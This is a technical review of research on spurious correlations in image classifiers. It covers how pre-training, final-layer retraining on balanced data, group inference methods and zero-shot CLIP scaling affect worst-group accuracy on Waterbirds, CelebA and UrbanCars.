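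The cat and dog example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem shows why so little data can make a large difference. Training on the biased photographs gave the object cue a weight of 1.39 and the background 2.20. In balanced photographs, the background indicates the correct animal only half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the object weight stays at 1.39. Accuracy on indoor dogs rises from 0% to 80%, the share of animals for which the object cue is correct. Average accuracy on photographs with the original bias falls from 90% to 80%, because the classifier no longer uses a cue that was usually correct.

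### Standard training learns the bird as well

Izmailov and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. After standard training, worst-group accuracy was 68.8%. Retraining the final layer on balanced data raised it to 91.1%. They also trained the network with Group DRO, which requires group labels for the whole training set. That network reached 90.6% before its final layer was retrained and 90% afterwards.

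Group DRO's advantage of almost 22 points disappeared once both networks' final layers were retrained on balanced data. Two other methods, which reweight the loss by the size of each group or class, gave similar results. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed for robustness beat standard training by more than one or two points after this retraining. Group DRO had evidently improved how the network weighted its features, with little effect on how well those features described the bird.

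Group DRO networks trained without early stopping often had poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining the final layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. This suggests that long training makes the final layer rely more on the background, while the features still contain information about the bird. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, the network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings, about five points below the best, but the highest after retraining.

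DFR leaves information about the background in the features. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a balanced classifier to predict land or water instead of the kind of bird, its worst-group accuracy was about 91%, roughly the same as the bird classifier's. Fitting another final layer to biased data can therefore bring the worst-group failures back.

Ghosal and colleagues' linear probes probably scored low largely because they were trained on biased data. A ResNet-50 whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy when its final layer was trained on balanced data. Fine-tuning the features on Waterbirds first raised that to 92.9%, which differs from the 91.1% above because it comes from a separate set of experiments. The pre-trained features therefore already contained most of the information needed for the worst group.

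### What a stronger pre-trained network adds

If standard training learns useful features anyway, the choice of pre-trained network could matter less than the earlier comparisons suggested. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with 78 models on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA, varying the architecture and the pre-training.

Before retraining, average accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy. Many of the Waterbirds models scored about 20% on the worst group whatever their average. On CelebA, the best worst-group score (51%) came from a ResNet-101 with 95.45% average accuracy, while a much larger ConvNeXt had a higher average (96.2%) but a lower worst-group score. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy on both datasets, and the models with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy.

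The best results came from ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. It reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The table compares it with the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard training | Balanced final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 68.8% | 91.1% |
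| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet-1k | 88.9% | 97.2% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt Large cut worst-group errors by 64% with standard training and by 69% with a balanced final layer. Balancing the final layer cut them by 71% for ResNet-50 and by 75% for ConvNeXt Large. The two changes thus seem to work almost independently here, and either one alone helps about as much as the other. ConvNeXt Large is also bigger and newer than ResNet-50, so its pre-training data explain only part of its advantage.

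Average accuracy and retrained worst-group accuracy follow a straight line, so when the final layer is retrained on balanced data, improvements that raise average accuracy can be expected to help the worst group too. The line doesn't settle whether pre-training has a special benefit for the worst group. It fits networks with many kinds of pre-training together, with no separate line for networks trained from scratch, so it can't be used to measure effective robustness.

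Comparing models of the same size gives better evidence of what pre-training itself contributes. Izmailov and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random weights and from several kinds of ImageNet-1k pre-training, then retrained the final layer each time. Starting from random weights gave much worse results than pre-training on Waterbirds. It was also worse on CelebA, but the gap was much smaller. CelebA has over thirty times as many training images, so a network can learn more of what it needs from those images alone. Pre-training with labels worked best, though three methods that use no labels came close.

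Waterbirds may exaggerate the benefit of bigger pre-training sets. ConvNeXt Large, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, reached 94% without training its features on Waterbirds and 94.3% after training them. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k has categories for many of the Waterbirds species, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pre-training. This supports the suspicion that networks in the fine-tuning experiments gained partly because they had already learned about birds. On CelebA, where pre-training helps less directly, the best network without task training reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% after training.

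### Linear probes on biased data

Mehta and colleagues argue that large networks do well without a balanced final layer, which requires group labels. They froze 18 networks and trained linear probes on the ordinary, biased Waterbirds training set. Some of the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, others on SWAG (a much larger collection with hashtags as labels), and a third set on SWAG and then ImageNet.

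The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the error ratio in brackets. RegNetY is a family of convolutional networks.

| Frozen network | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% (2.1) | 74.9% (1.9) | 77.8% (1.9) |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% (2.0) | 78.9% (2.2) | 87.1% (2.2) |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% (2.0) | 83.0% (2.5) | 85.7% (2.2) |

More data helped every network, and the larger transformer gained more than the smaller one. The best result, 90.1%, came from ViT-H/14, a still larger transformer trained on both collections. But worst-group error stayed at about twice the overall error throughout the table, which suggests that SWAG reduced errors by a similar proportion on the worst group and on the test set as a whole. These ratios are not comparable with those based on training-set weights, because Mehta and colleagues count every test image equally in the overall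 accuracy.

Mehta and colleagues compare their 90.1% with the 89.2% that others had reached with Group DRO, and conclude that a good feature extractor is enough. But the Group DRO figure comes from a ResNet-50, and their own probe on a ResNet-50 scored 69.7%, almost 20 points lower. The comparison therefore shows that a very large network can make up for an uncorrected bias, but not that correcting the bias is unnecessary. The frozen ConvNeXt Large reached 94% with a balanced final layer.

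Mehta and colleagues also used validation-set group labels to tune the probes, choosing the learning rate and weight decay that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Such choices can matter a good deal. Another team, using a different optimiser and no regularisation, measured a worst-group accuracy of only 60.2% for a probe on a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50.

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on three sizes of CLIP, using group labels and the Group DRO objective. Both average and worst-group accuracy improved with the size of the model and its pre-training data. When they used the same family of models through prompts alone, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy did not shrink with scale. The larger models' features therefore contained more of the relevant information, but prompting did not necessarily make use of it.

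### Locating the background in frozen features

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove background information from the features before training the classifier. They used three frozen networks: a ResNet-50, a RegNetY trained on SWAG and then ImageNet, and DINOv2, which learned without labels.

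Their simplest method scores each feature by where in the image it gets its value. A segmentation model marks the pixels that show the bird, and an attribution method estimates how much each pixel affects the feature. The score is

*s* = (average influence of bird pixels) − (average influence of background pixels)

averaged over the training images. They then kept only the features with the highest scores and trained an ordinary probe on the biased data. This costs no group labels, but it does require bird masks.

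The second method looks for combinations of features. A linear autoencoder, a network that compresses or rearranges its input and then reconstructs it, splits the features into three parts. The first must predict the label, the second must predict the background, and the third holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. The training loss also penalises statistical dependence between the first two parts. An ordinary probe then uses only the label part. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

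| Input to the probe | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Features chosen with bird masks | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Label part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Label part, reduced to 20 dimensions | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| All features, trained with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Choosing individual features helped with ResNet-50 and RegNetY but made almost no difference with DINOv2. In DINOv2, a typical feature seems to mix bird and background, so deleting it removes information about both. The autoencoder could still separate them, which means the mixture is largely linear.

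The last row uses images from the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so comparing it with the first row isolates the harm from the biased data. The first row fell short by 22.7 points for ResNet-50, 10.6 for RegNetY and 6.1 for DINOv2. Better pre-training apparently raised the balanced probe's score and brought the biased probe closer to it. The smaller gap fits the cat and dog example, in which a more reliable object cue gained weight even with biased training data.

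The 82.9% in the last row isn't a strict limit on what the features can achieve, although Darbinyan and colleagues call it an upper bound. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% with a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 and far fewer balanced images. They balanced the two classes as well as the backgrounds, which probably explains part of the difference.

Using the autoencoder as a practical remedy requires a group label for each of the 4,795 training images, and anyone with those labels could balance the training set directly. The autoencoder is mainly useful as evidence that the pre-trained features contain separable descriptions of bird and background.

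### Sixty-four images of women

Balanced data and pre-training might fix different failures, since balanced data removes a misleading cue and pre-training helps with unfamiliar images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They gave 80% of the training images a tint specific to their class, while the test images had random tints and a black border. A model therefore had to classify the test images without relying on tint and despite a border that was absent from the training images.

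Pre-training and training on randomly tinted images each gave some effective robustness. Together they gave the highest accuracy on the test images, though not the highest effective robustness. Many misclassified images were corrected by only one of the two remedies, which supports the idea that they address partly different errors. The same researchers found a clearer separation between the errors each remedy corrected when they combined pre-training with DFR on satellite images.

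Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended this idea in a hair-colour experiment. If pre-training lets a model handle unfamiliar faces, the fine-tuning data may not need to be varied, and a small dataset is much easier to clean. They took 32 CelebA photographs, all of women, and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each, with blond hair changed to brown or black and other hair changed to blond. Because the editor sometimes altered skin tone or eye colour too, they kept only its changes to the hair region. In the resulting 64 images, age, hairstyle and every other attribute occurred equally often with both labels.

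Fine-tuning on 64 edited images gave CLIP high accuracy and the high effective robustness it lacked after fine-tuning on the full CelebA training set. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also had high effective robustness, but their accuracy remained much lower even with many more examples. The robustness came from the quality of the data, while pre-training made a tiny dataset sufficient for good accuracy.

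The worst group in CelebA is blond men, but the 64 images show only women. Gender therefore cannot predict hair colour in them, so fine-tuning does not teach the model to associate the two. Its accuracy on men depends on how well it extrapolates. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy on men against accuracy on women, CLIP was above the line for networks trained from scratch, as their rule of thumb predicts.

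Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also gave high effective robustness, although the edited pairs worked better. The only group information this requires is that everyone in the unedited photographs is a woman.

The figure of 64 somewhat understates the effort. To choose the learning rate, the researchers averaged results over 32 sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. They also had to know which attributes to hold constant. But their reported scores are averages over 64 random sets, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection.

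### Using a prompt to find the groups

For many tasks, somebody can name the spurious attribute but nobody has labelled it. Setlur and colleagues use a pre-trained model to do the labelling. Their method, Prompting for Robustness, has two stages. First, CLIP receives descriptions of the possible backgrounds and predicts which one each training image shows. The known label and the predicted background together place the image in a group. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP features then trains with the Group DRO objective, using the predicted groups in place of true ones:

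minimise over *f* the maximum over groups *G* of the average loss of *f* on *G*

CLIP is well suited to the first stage. It identified the background in Waterbirds with 96.3% average accuracy and 90.6% worst-group accuracy, much better than it identified the bird. On CelebA, Setlur and colleagues swapped the usual roles, making gender the label and hair colour the spurious attribute. CLIP predicted hair colour with 99.2% average accuracy and 95.0% worst-group accuracy.

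| Worst-group accuracy (average accuracy) | Waterbirds | CelebA, predicting gender |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 70.7% (98.8%) | 54.8% (95.0%) |
| Prompting for Robustness | 91.1% (94.3%) | 88.1% (92.0%) |
| Group DRO with true groups | 93.2% (94.4%) | 90.8% (92.3%) |

Replacing human group labels with predicted ones lowered worst-group accuracy by two to three points. Average accuracy was three to four points below that of the standard probe, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that usually works.

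Setlur and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the worst-group error of their classifier is below a limit of the form

√(log(*C*·*K*/δ)/*n*) + err(attribute)

up to constant factors, where *C* measures the complexity of the set of possible classifiers, *K* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The square root is the error that would remain with perfect group labels. The other term is the model's error in predicting the spurious attribute, so each extra point of labelling error can add at most a proportional amount to the limit.

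Labelling errors may still be more damaging when the minority group is very small. If CLIP mislabelled 4% of the water backgrounds in Waterbirds as land, about 42 waterbirds on water would be grouped with the 56 that are actually on land. The results suggest that the method tolerates such mixing fairly well, at least on this dataset.

The method doesn't require group labels for the training set, but its users must know the spurious attribute and be able to describe it. The pre-trained model must also recognise the attribute, which is easy for water and forest but less certain for, say, a hospital's particular scanner.

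### Finding the groups without naming the attribute

In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) try to do without even the description. Their method deliberately trains a bad classifier, uses its mistakes to find the exceptions, and then trains a better classifier. Both classifiers are linear layers on frozen CLIP features.

The project step uses the text embeddings of the class names, such as "a photo of a waterbird". Stacking these embeddings as the rows of a matrix *Z*, the method multiplies each image's features by

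Π = *I* − *Z*ᵀ(*ZZ*ᵀ)⁻¹*Z*

which removes the directions that correspond to the class names. A classifier trained on what remains has less direct information about the bird and relies more on the background. The images it gets wrong are therefore likely to be those whose background points to the wrong label.

The probe step splits each class into images that the bad classifier got right and images it got wrong, which gives four inferred groups for Waterbirds. A new linear layer then learns to predict each image's group. During training, the method adds τ ln β to each group's score, where β is the group's share of the data and τ is a setting close to 1. This adjustment is about −4.4 for a group with 1.2% of the images, compared with −0.3 for one with 73%. To compensate, the layer learns to score the rare group higher, and those higher scores remain when the adjustment is removed at test time.

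The aggregate step adds the weights for the two groups in each class, which turns the group predictor back into an ordinary classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with the accuracies of a standard probe and DFR, both as reported by Zhu and colleagues.

| Dataset and frozen network | Standard probe | DFR | Project-Probe-Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
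| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.9% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| CelebA, CLIP ResNet-50 | 11.9% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.3% | 85.6% | 90.4% |

With a standard probe, the larger CLIP model led by 58 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. With Project-Probe-Aggregate, its lead on Waterbirds fell to 3 points, and it was slightly behind on CelebA. Much of the larger model's apparent advantage therefore came from how the standard probe used its features. DFR left a larger gap on Waterbirds than Project-Probe-Aggregate did, so the result depends partly on the correction method.

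The DFR baseline on ResNet-50 looks weak. Zhu and colleagues report 73.2% for it on Waterbirds, while their own method reached 86.8% when it was also given the true groups. Comparing their method with true and inferred groups is more informative, because only the source of the group labels changes. Inferring the groups lowered the score by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and by only 0.4 on CelebA.

Removing the class directions mattered most on CelebA. Without that step, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0% on CelebA, compared with a drop from 84.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds. The method also raised the larger CLIP model's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 94.8% on MetaShift, a collection of real photographs with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

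Project-Probe-Aggregate uses no group labels for training images, but Zhu and colleagues selected the final Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This considerably reduces the labelling the method saves over DFR, which can train its final layer on the same group-labelled validation images. A user with no group labels would have to choose the settings another way, and these results don't show how well the method would then work.

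### Balanced images with biased labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker teacher network learns from a small labelled dataset, then labels a larger set of images for a stronger pre-trained student network. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examined what happens when a minority group makes up a share η_ℓ of the teacher's labelled data and a share η_u of the images it labels for the student.

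The analysis uses a linear regression model in the limit of large datasets and many features. When minority examples make up the same share of the teacher's data (η_ℓ) and the student's data (η_u), the student always improves on the teacher, provided the teacher labels enough images. When the shares differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher however many images it receives, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. If the teacher's data contain 5% minority examples, this quantity is 0.01 when the student's data contain 15% and about 0.20 when they are fully balanced at 50%.

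Balancing the student's images can reduce the student's advantage over the teacher, because the teacher's labels still reflect the imbalance in its own data. DFR avoids this problem because its balanced images have correct labels. The theory concerns the student's improvement over the teacher, so it doesn't imply that a balanced set always lowers the student's accuracy.

To help when the shares differ, the three researchers retrain the student on the examples it labels most confidently, using a loss designed to limit the influence of wrong labels. This method needs no group labels. They report consistent gains over ordinary weak-to-strong training on Waterbirds and other image benchmarks, across ten teacher-student pairs.

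Their theory assumes that a stronger pre-trained network separates the core features from the background better than a weaker one does. The DINOv2 and ResNet-50 results above give some reason to believe this, since DINOv2's biased probe lost much less accuracy. But individual DINOv2 features mixed bird and background more than ResNet-50 features did, so better performance on the worst group doesn't necessarily mean that the network separates the two cleanly.

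## Zero-shot classifiers: the effects of model size and data size

Zero-shot classification uses no biased task data, so it tests only the pre-training and the wording of the descriptions. Setlur and colleagues rely on CLIP to recognise backgrounds in their Prompting for Robustness method, and they also tested how well CLIP recognises the birds.

CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 91.97% of Waterbirds images correctly on average, but only 59.38% in the worst group, when given the descriptions "This is the image of a waterbird" and "This is the image of a landbird". Its worst-group accuracy was 90.55% when it classified the backgrounds instead, using the descriptions "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest".

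The average accuracy for birds must give more weight to the large groups, because an unweighted mean of the four groups could be at most 89.8%. This weighting explains part of the 32.6-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

Setlur and colleagues repeated the test with three versions of CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14). The gap shrank in the larger networks for backgrounds but not for birds. Eight language models showed a similar pattern on two text tasks, and the researchers conclude that scaling up models and pre-training data doesn't make zero-shot classification more robust. The evidence from images is thin, because ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ in the width of their image patches (32 and 16 pixels) but have almost the same number of parameters. The image comparison therefore contains only one real step in model size, and it doesn't separate the effect of data size.

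### How much the wording matters

Published scores for the same benchmark vary widely. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report a worst-group accuracy of 27.6% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, 32 points below what Setlur and colleagues measured for the same architecture. The prompts are the most likely reason for the difference. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives 70.1% for an OpenAI CLIP model, again on waterbirds in front of land, but this figure may come from a different network.

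SAGE is a method for choosing prompts without any labelled images. It starts with a set of templates, such as "a photo of a [class]", and calculates a separation score for each template *j* and image:

σⱼ = (highest similarity to any class) − (lowest similarity to any class)

For each image, the method keeps the few templates with the highest scores and averages their predictions. The reasoning is that a template that captures the bird will separate the classes, while one that ties the image to its background will score them almost alike. But a template that responds strongly to the background would also separate the classes, and would favour the wrong one for a waterbird on land. The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for four of the five networks tested and lowered it by three points for the fifth.

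The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three of these networks.

| Prompts | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.0% | 27.5% | 27.6% |
| Chosen by SAGE | 41.3% | 46.0% | 47.8% |

The ResNet-50 leads by more than 13 points with ordinary prompts but comes last with SAGE's prompts. A ranking of zero-shot models by worst-group accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the prompt wording suits each model. The two transformers score about the same as each other in both rows, which supports Setlur and colleagues' finding that the larger one has no clear advantage on this dataset.

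Setlur and colleagues tried prompts that mention the spurious attribute and ask the model to ignore it, and report that these made no substantive difference. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by only two points. But on CelebA, where they had CLIP predict gender, it rose from 77.69% to 86.73%. CLIP matches text with images and does not follow instructions, so the new wording probably helped for some other reason.

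### UrbanCars

The largest study of zero-shot robustness uses UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because benchmarks such as Waterbirds contain only one. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background scene and a second object on the right. The car is labelled "urban" (classes such as sedans and hatchbacks) or "country" (classes such as trucks and vans). The background is also urban (an alley or a crosswalk) or country (a forest or field road), and the second object is urban (a fireplug or stop sign) or country (a cow or horse). The combinations of label, background and object type make eight groups.

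In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and so does the object, independently of the background. Within each class, both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. *ExMap* (2024) reports 4,000 training images per class, so only about ten images per class show a car whose background and object both match the wrong label.

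With standard training on these images, a ResNet-50 in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reached 98.5% accuracy on data with the original proportions but only 20.0% on the worst single group. Its accuracy was about 90% when only the background was misleading, 88% when only the object was, and 37% when both were.

Zero-shot models use only the test images, which are divided equally among the eight groups. The test set has 1,000 images, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), so each group has 125. A group score near 50% therefore has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/125) = 4.5 percentage points, or a margin of error of about ±9 points. At 80%, the margin is ±7 points. A difference of less than ten points between two models could easily be due to chance.

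Taking the lowest of eight noisy scores also makes the result too low on average. A model that was truly 80% accurate on every group would typically have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 75%.

### Results for 194 models

Earlier work on scaling gave reason to expect steady gains. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) fitted the zero-shot error *E* of CLIP-style models to a power law in training compute *C*:

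*E* = β*C*^α

For models trained on the public LAION datasets, α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on shifted versions of ImageNet. Ten times the compute therefore reduces errors by about 22% on ImageNet and about 26% on the shifted versions. If spurious correlations behaved like these shifts, larger models trained on more data should also do better on the worst group.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public repository of CLIP-style networks. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The study measured each model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA (the usual blond-hair task) and UrbanCars. It then calculated Spearman's rank correlation,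 which is 1 if two quantities rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Zero-shot scores depend on how the prompt is worded, so the researchers repeated the CelebA and UrbanCars analysis with the 80 prompt templates normally used for ImageNet. The table gives both sets of correlations.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
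|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Parameters, 80 templates | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Data size, 80 templates | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that model size stops mattering as the bias becomes more complex, while data size continues to help. The order of the three benchmarks is the same with either set of prompts. However, the near-zero correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rises to 0.19 with the 80 templates, which is large enough to be significant at the 1% level by the study's own tests. With those templates, model size is therefore weakly related to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The ImageNet prompts were the same both times, yet the correlation with data size changed from 0.59 to 0.53, which is unexplained.

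ImageNet accuracy is only weakly correlated with performance on UrbanCars (0.27). One SigLIP model with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet has a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on UrbanCars, the highest reported for any single model. A much larger CLIP model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.0%) scores 31.2%, which is still above the 20.0% of the ResNet-50 trained on the biased UrbanCars data.

### Comparing models that differ only in size

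Large models often have more training data, smaller patches and newer training recipes, so a correlation across 194 models can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found eleven sets of models that share a family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size and differ only in the size of the vision transformer. Within these sets, a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.63 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars.

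The averages cover 26 comparisons, which are all the possible pairs within eleven sets, so one unusual model can count several times. The set trained on LAION-2B has four sizes and contributes six pairs. From smallest to largest, its UrbanCars scores are 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The second model's low score causes one large loss and two large gains.

The published scores also show where the average loss comes from. Five of the 26 pairs compare the B and L sizes of Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models at various resolutions.

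| Comparisons | Number of pairs | Mean change on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and SigLIP 2, from B to L | 5 | −29.8 points |
| All other pairs | 21 | +1.9 points |
| All pairs | 26 | −4.2 points |

Without those five pairs, larger models did slightly better on average. The five losses range from 10 to 48 points and are probably real, but they come from two closely related product lines that share a training dataset. They don't show that size is harmful within those lines, because the SigLIP model that scored 86.4% has an image encoder of about 400 million parameters, more than the L size has.

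Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set avoids counting models repeatedly. The mean change on UrbanCars is then −10.8 points, with a drop in six sets, a gain in four and no change in one. The margin of error is about 12 points if the eleven sets are treated as independent, which they are not. These comparisons are good evidence that extra parameters bring no dependable gain on UrbanCars, but much weaker evidence that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy.

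On CelebA, the mean change of −0.56 points is too small to interpret with much confidence. The test set has 180 blond men, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points.

### Label bias and missing words

Jumps of 20 or 40 points between neighbouring models are too large to be sampling error. One possible cause is that a zero-shot classifier favours one label for every image, whatever the background.

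Suppose a model's score for "urban" minus its score for "country" is typically +1 for an urban car and −1 for a country car, and that the background and the second object each add or subtract 0.4. For an urban car with a country background and a cow, the difference is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model labels it correctly. If slightly rewording the prompts lowers the difference by 0.3 for every image, this car falls to −0.1 and the model mislabels it. The model would now mislabel most similar images too, although the background and the cow influence it as much as before. We therefore can't tell from worst-group accuracy whether the scores have shifted in this way or the model relies more on spurious attributes.

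The UrbanCars prompts make such a shift plausible. Each prompt is "a photo of a [type] car", where the type is compact, sports or sedan for urban cars and truck, jeep or pickup for country cars. The dataset's country cars also include vans, which have no prompt. A model that scores a van as closer to "compact car" than to "truck car" will misclassify it on a forest road as well as in an alley. With only 125 images per group, one type of car that is often misclassified could change the score considerably.

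Li and colleagues recommend separate measures for this dataset because worst-group accuracy mainly reflects groups in which both cues mislead. They calculate three gaps by subtracting ordinary accuracy from accuracy on images where only the background is unusual, on those where only the object is unusual, and on those where both are. Sarridis and colleagues don't report these gaps, but they give correlations for the four corresponding parts of the test set.

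| Test images | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at using context, which helps when the context fits the car and becomes unreliable when it doesn't. The table suggests a narrower explanation, in which the kind of spurious attribute may matter more than the number. The correlation with model size is almost as high when only the background misleads as when nothing does, but it drops when the second object misleads, whether or not the background does too. The extra parameters may help a network notice a second object, such as a cow, as well as the car, but apparently they don't make it more vulnerable to a misleading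 background.

In the data-size column, models trained on more data do better on images where the background and the other object both match the car, and the improvement is about as large, in rank terms, as on images where both conflict with it. More data therefore seems to improve car recognition in general, with no sign that it specifically reduces reliance on the background or the other object.

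### Does more data help beyond a billion pairs?

Some of the 24 datasets are so small that models trained on them can barely classify anything. CommonPool, a set of web images released in four sizes for research on data selection, shows how much dataset size matters. The scores are averages over the models trained on each size.

| CommonPool size | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
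|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million pairs | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million pairs | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion pairs | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion pairs | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

All of the improvement on UrbanCars comes before one billion pairs, while most of the improvement on CelebA comes after. A model with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet fails on UrbanCars because it has learned very little about cars. Including such models strengthens the correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy but provides little evidence about spurious correlations.

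The study lists average scores for 19 datasets, each used by at least three models. Across these averages, the rank correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy is 0.63 on UrbanCars and 0.66 on CelebA. Leaving out the three datasets with 128 million pairs or fewer lowers the correlations to 0.38 and 0.43. With 16 datasets, a correlation below about 0.5 is not statistically significant, so the trend among larger datasets could be chance. This calculation is cruder than one based on individual models, because it gives each dataset equal weight however many models were trained on it. But it suggests that much of the reported benefit of more data comes from avoiding very small datasets, which few people choosing a model today would consider.

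Comparing the same architecture across datasets gives a more direct test. The study's figures on patch size include the base-size CLIP transformer trained on six datasets, with these worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars:

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% |
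| OpenAI-400M | 29.6% | 51.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 70.4% | 61.2% |

Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the score by 14 points with large patches but by only 0.8 points, or a single image, with small ones. The difference between MetaCLIP-400M and CommonCrawl-2.5B was similarly 15 points with large patches and negligible with small ones. More data and smaller patches seem to be partial substitutes here. Across seven pre-training datasets, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, probably because a network with coarser patches represents a small car in less detail. Patch size made little difference on CelebA, where a face fills the picture.

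Datasets of the same size can also give very different results, so their contents evidently matter a good deal. Three of the datasets have 400 million pairs, and models trained on OpenAI's score at least 15 points lower than models trained on the other two, at both patch sizes.

### Curated data

Sarridis and colleagues argue that curation, the selection of better image-text pairs, can raise worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. For example, models trained on DFNDR-2B average 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the difference to curation alone.

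Comparing models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B with those trained on DFNDR-2B doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The CommonCrawl-2.5B models include very large vision transformers, while DFNDR-2B is the training set of MobileCLIP2, a family of compact networks. DFNDR-2B also adds "dataset reinforcement" to the filtering, in which other strong models supply extra training signals for each image. Learning from these signals gives a model an advantage that filtering can't provide.

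DFN-2B, which uses the same kind of filtering without the reinforcement, averages 62.8%. About 16 of the 25 points separate it from DFNDR-2B, and only about nine separate it from CommonCrawl-2.5B. That nine-point comparison still involves different networks, and the CommonCrawl-2.5B scores have a standard deviation of almost 19 points. LAION-2B, which is only loosely filtered, averages 62.2%, almost the same as DFN-2B.

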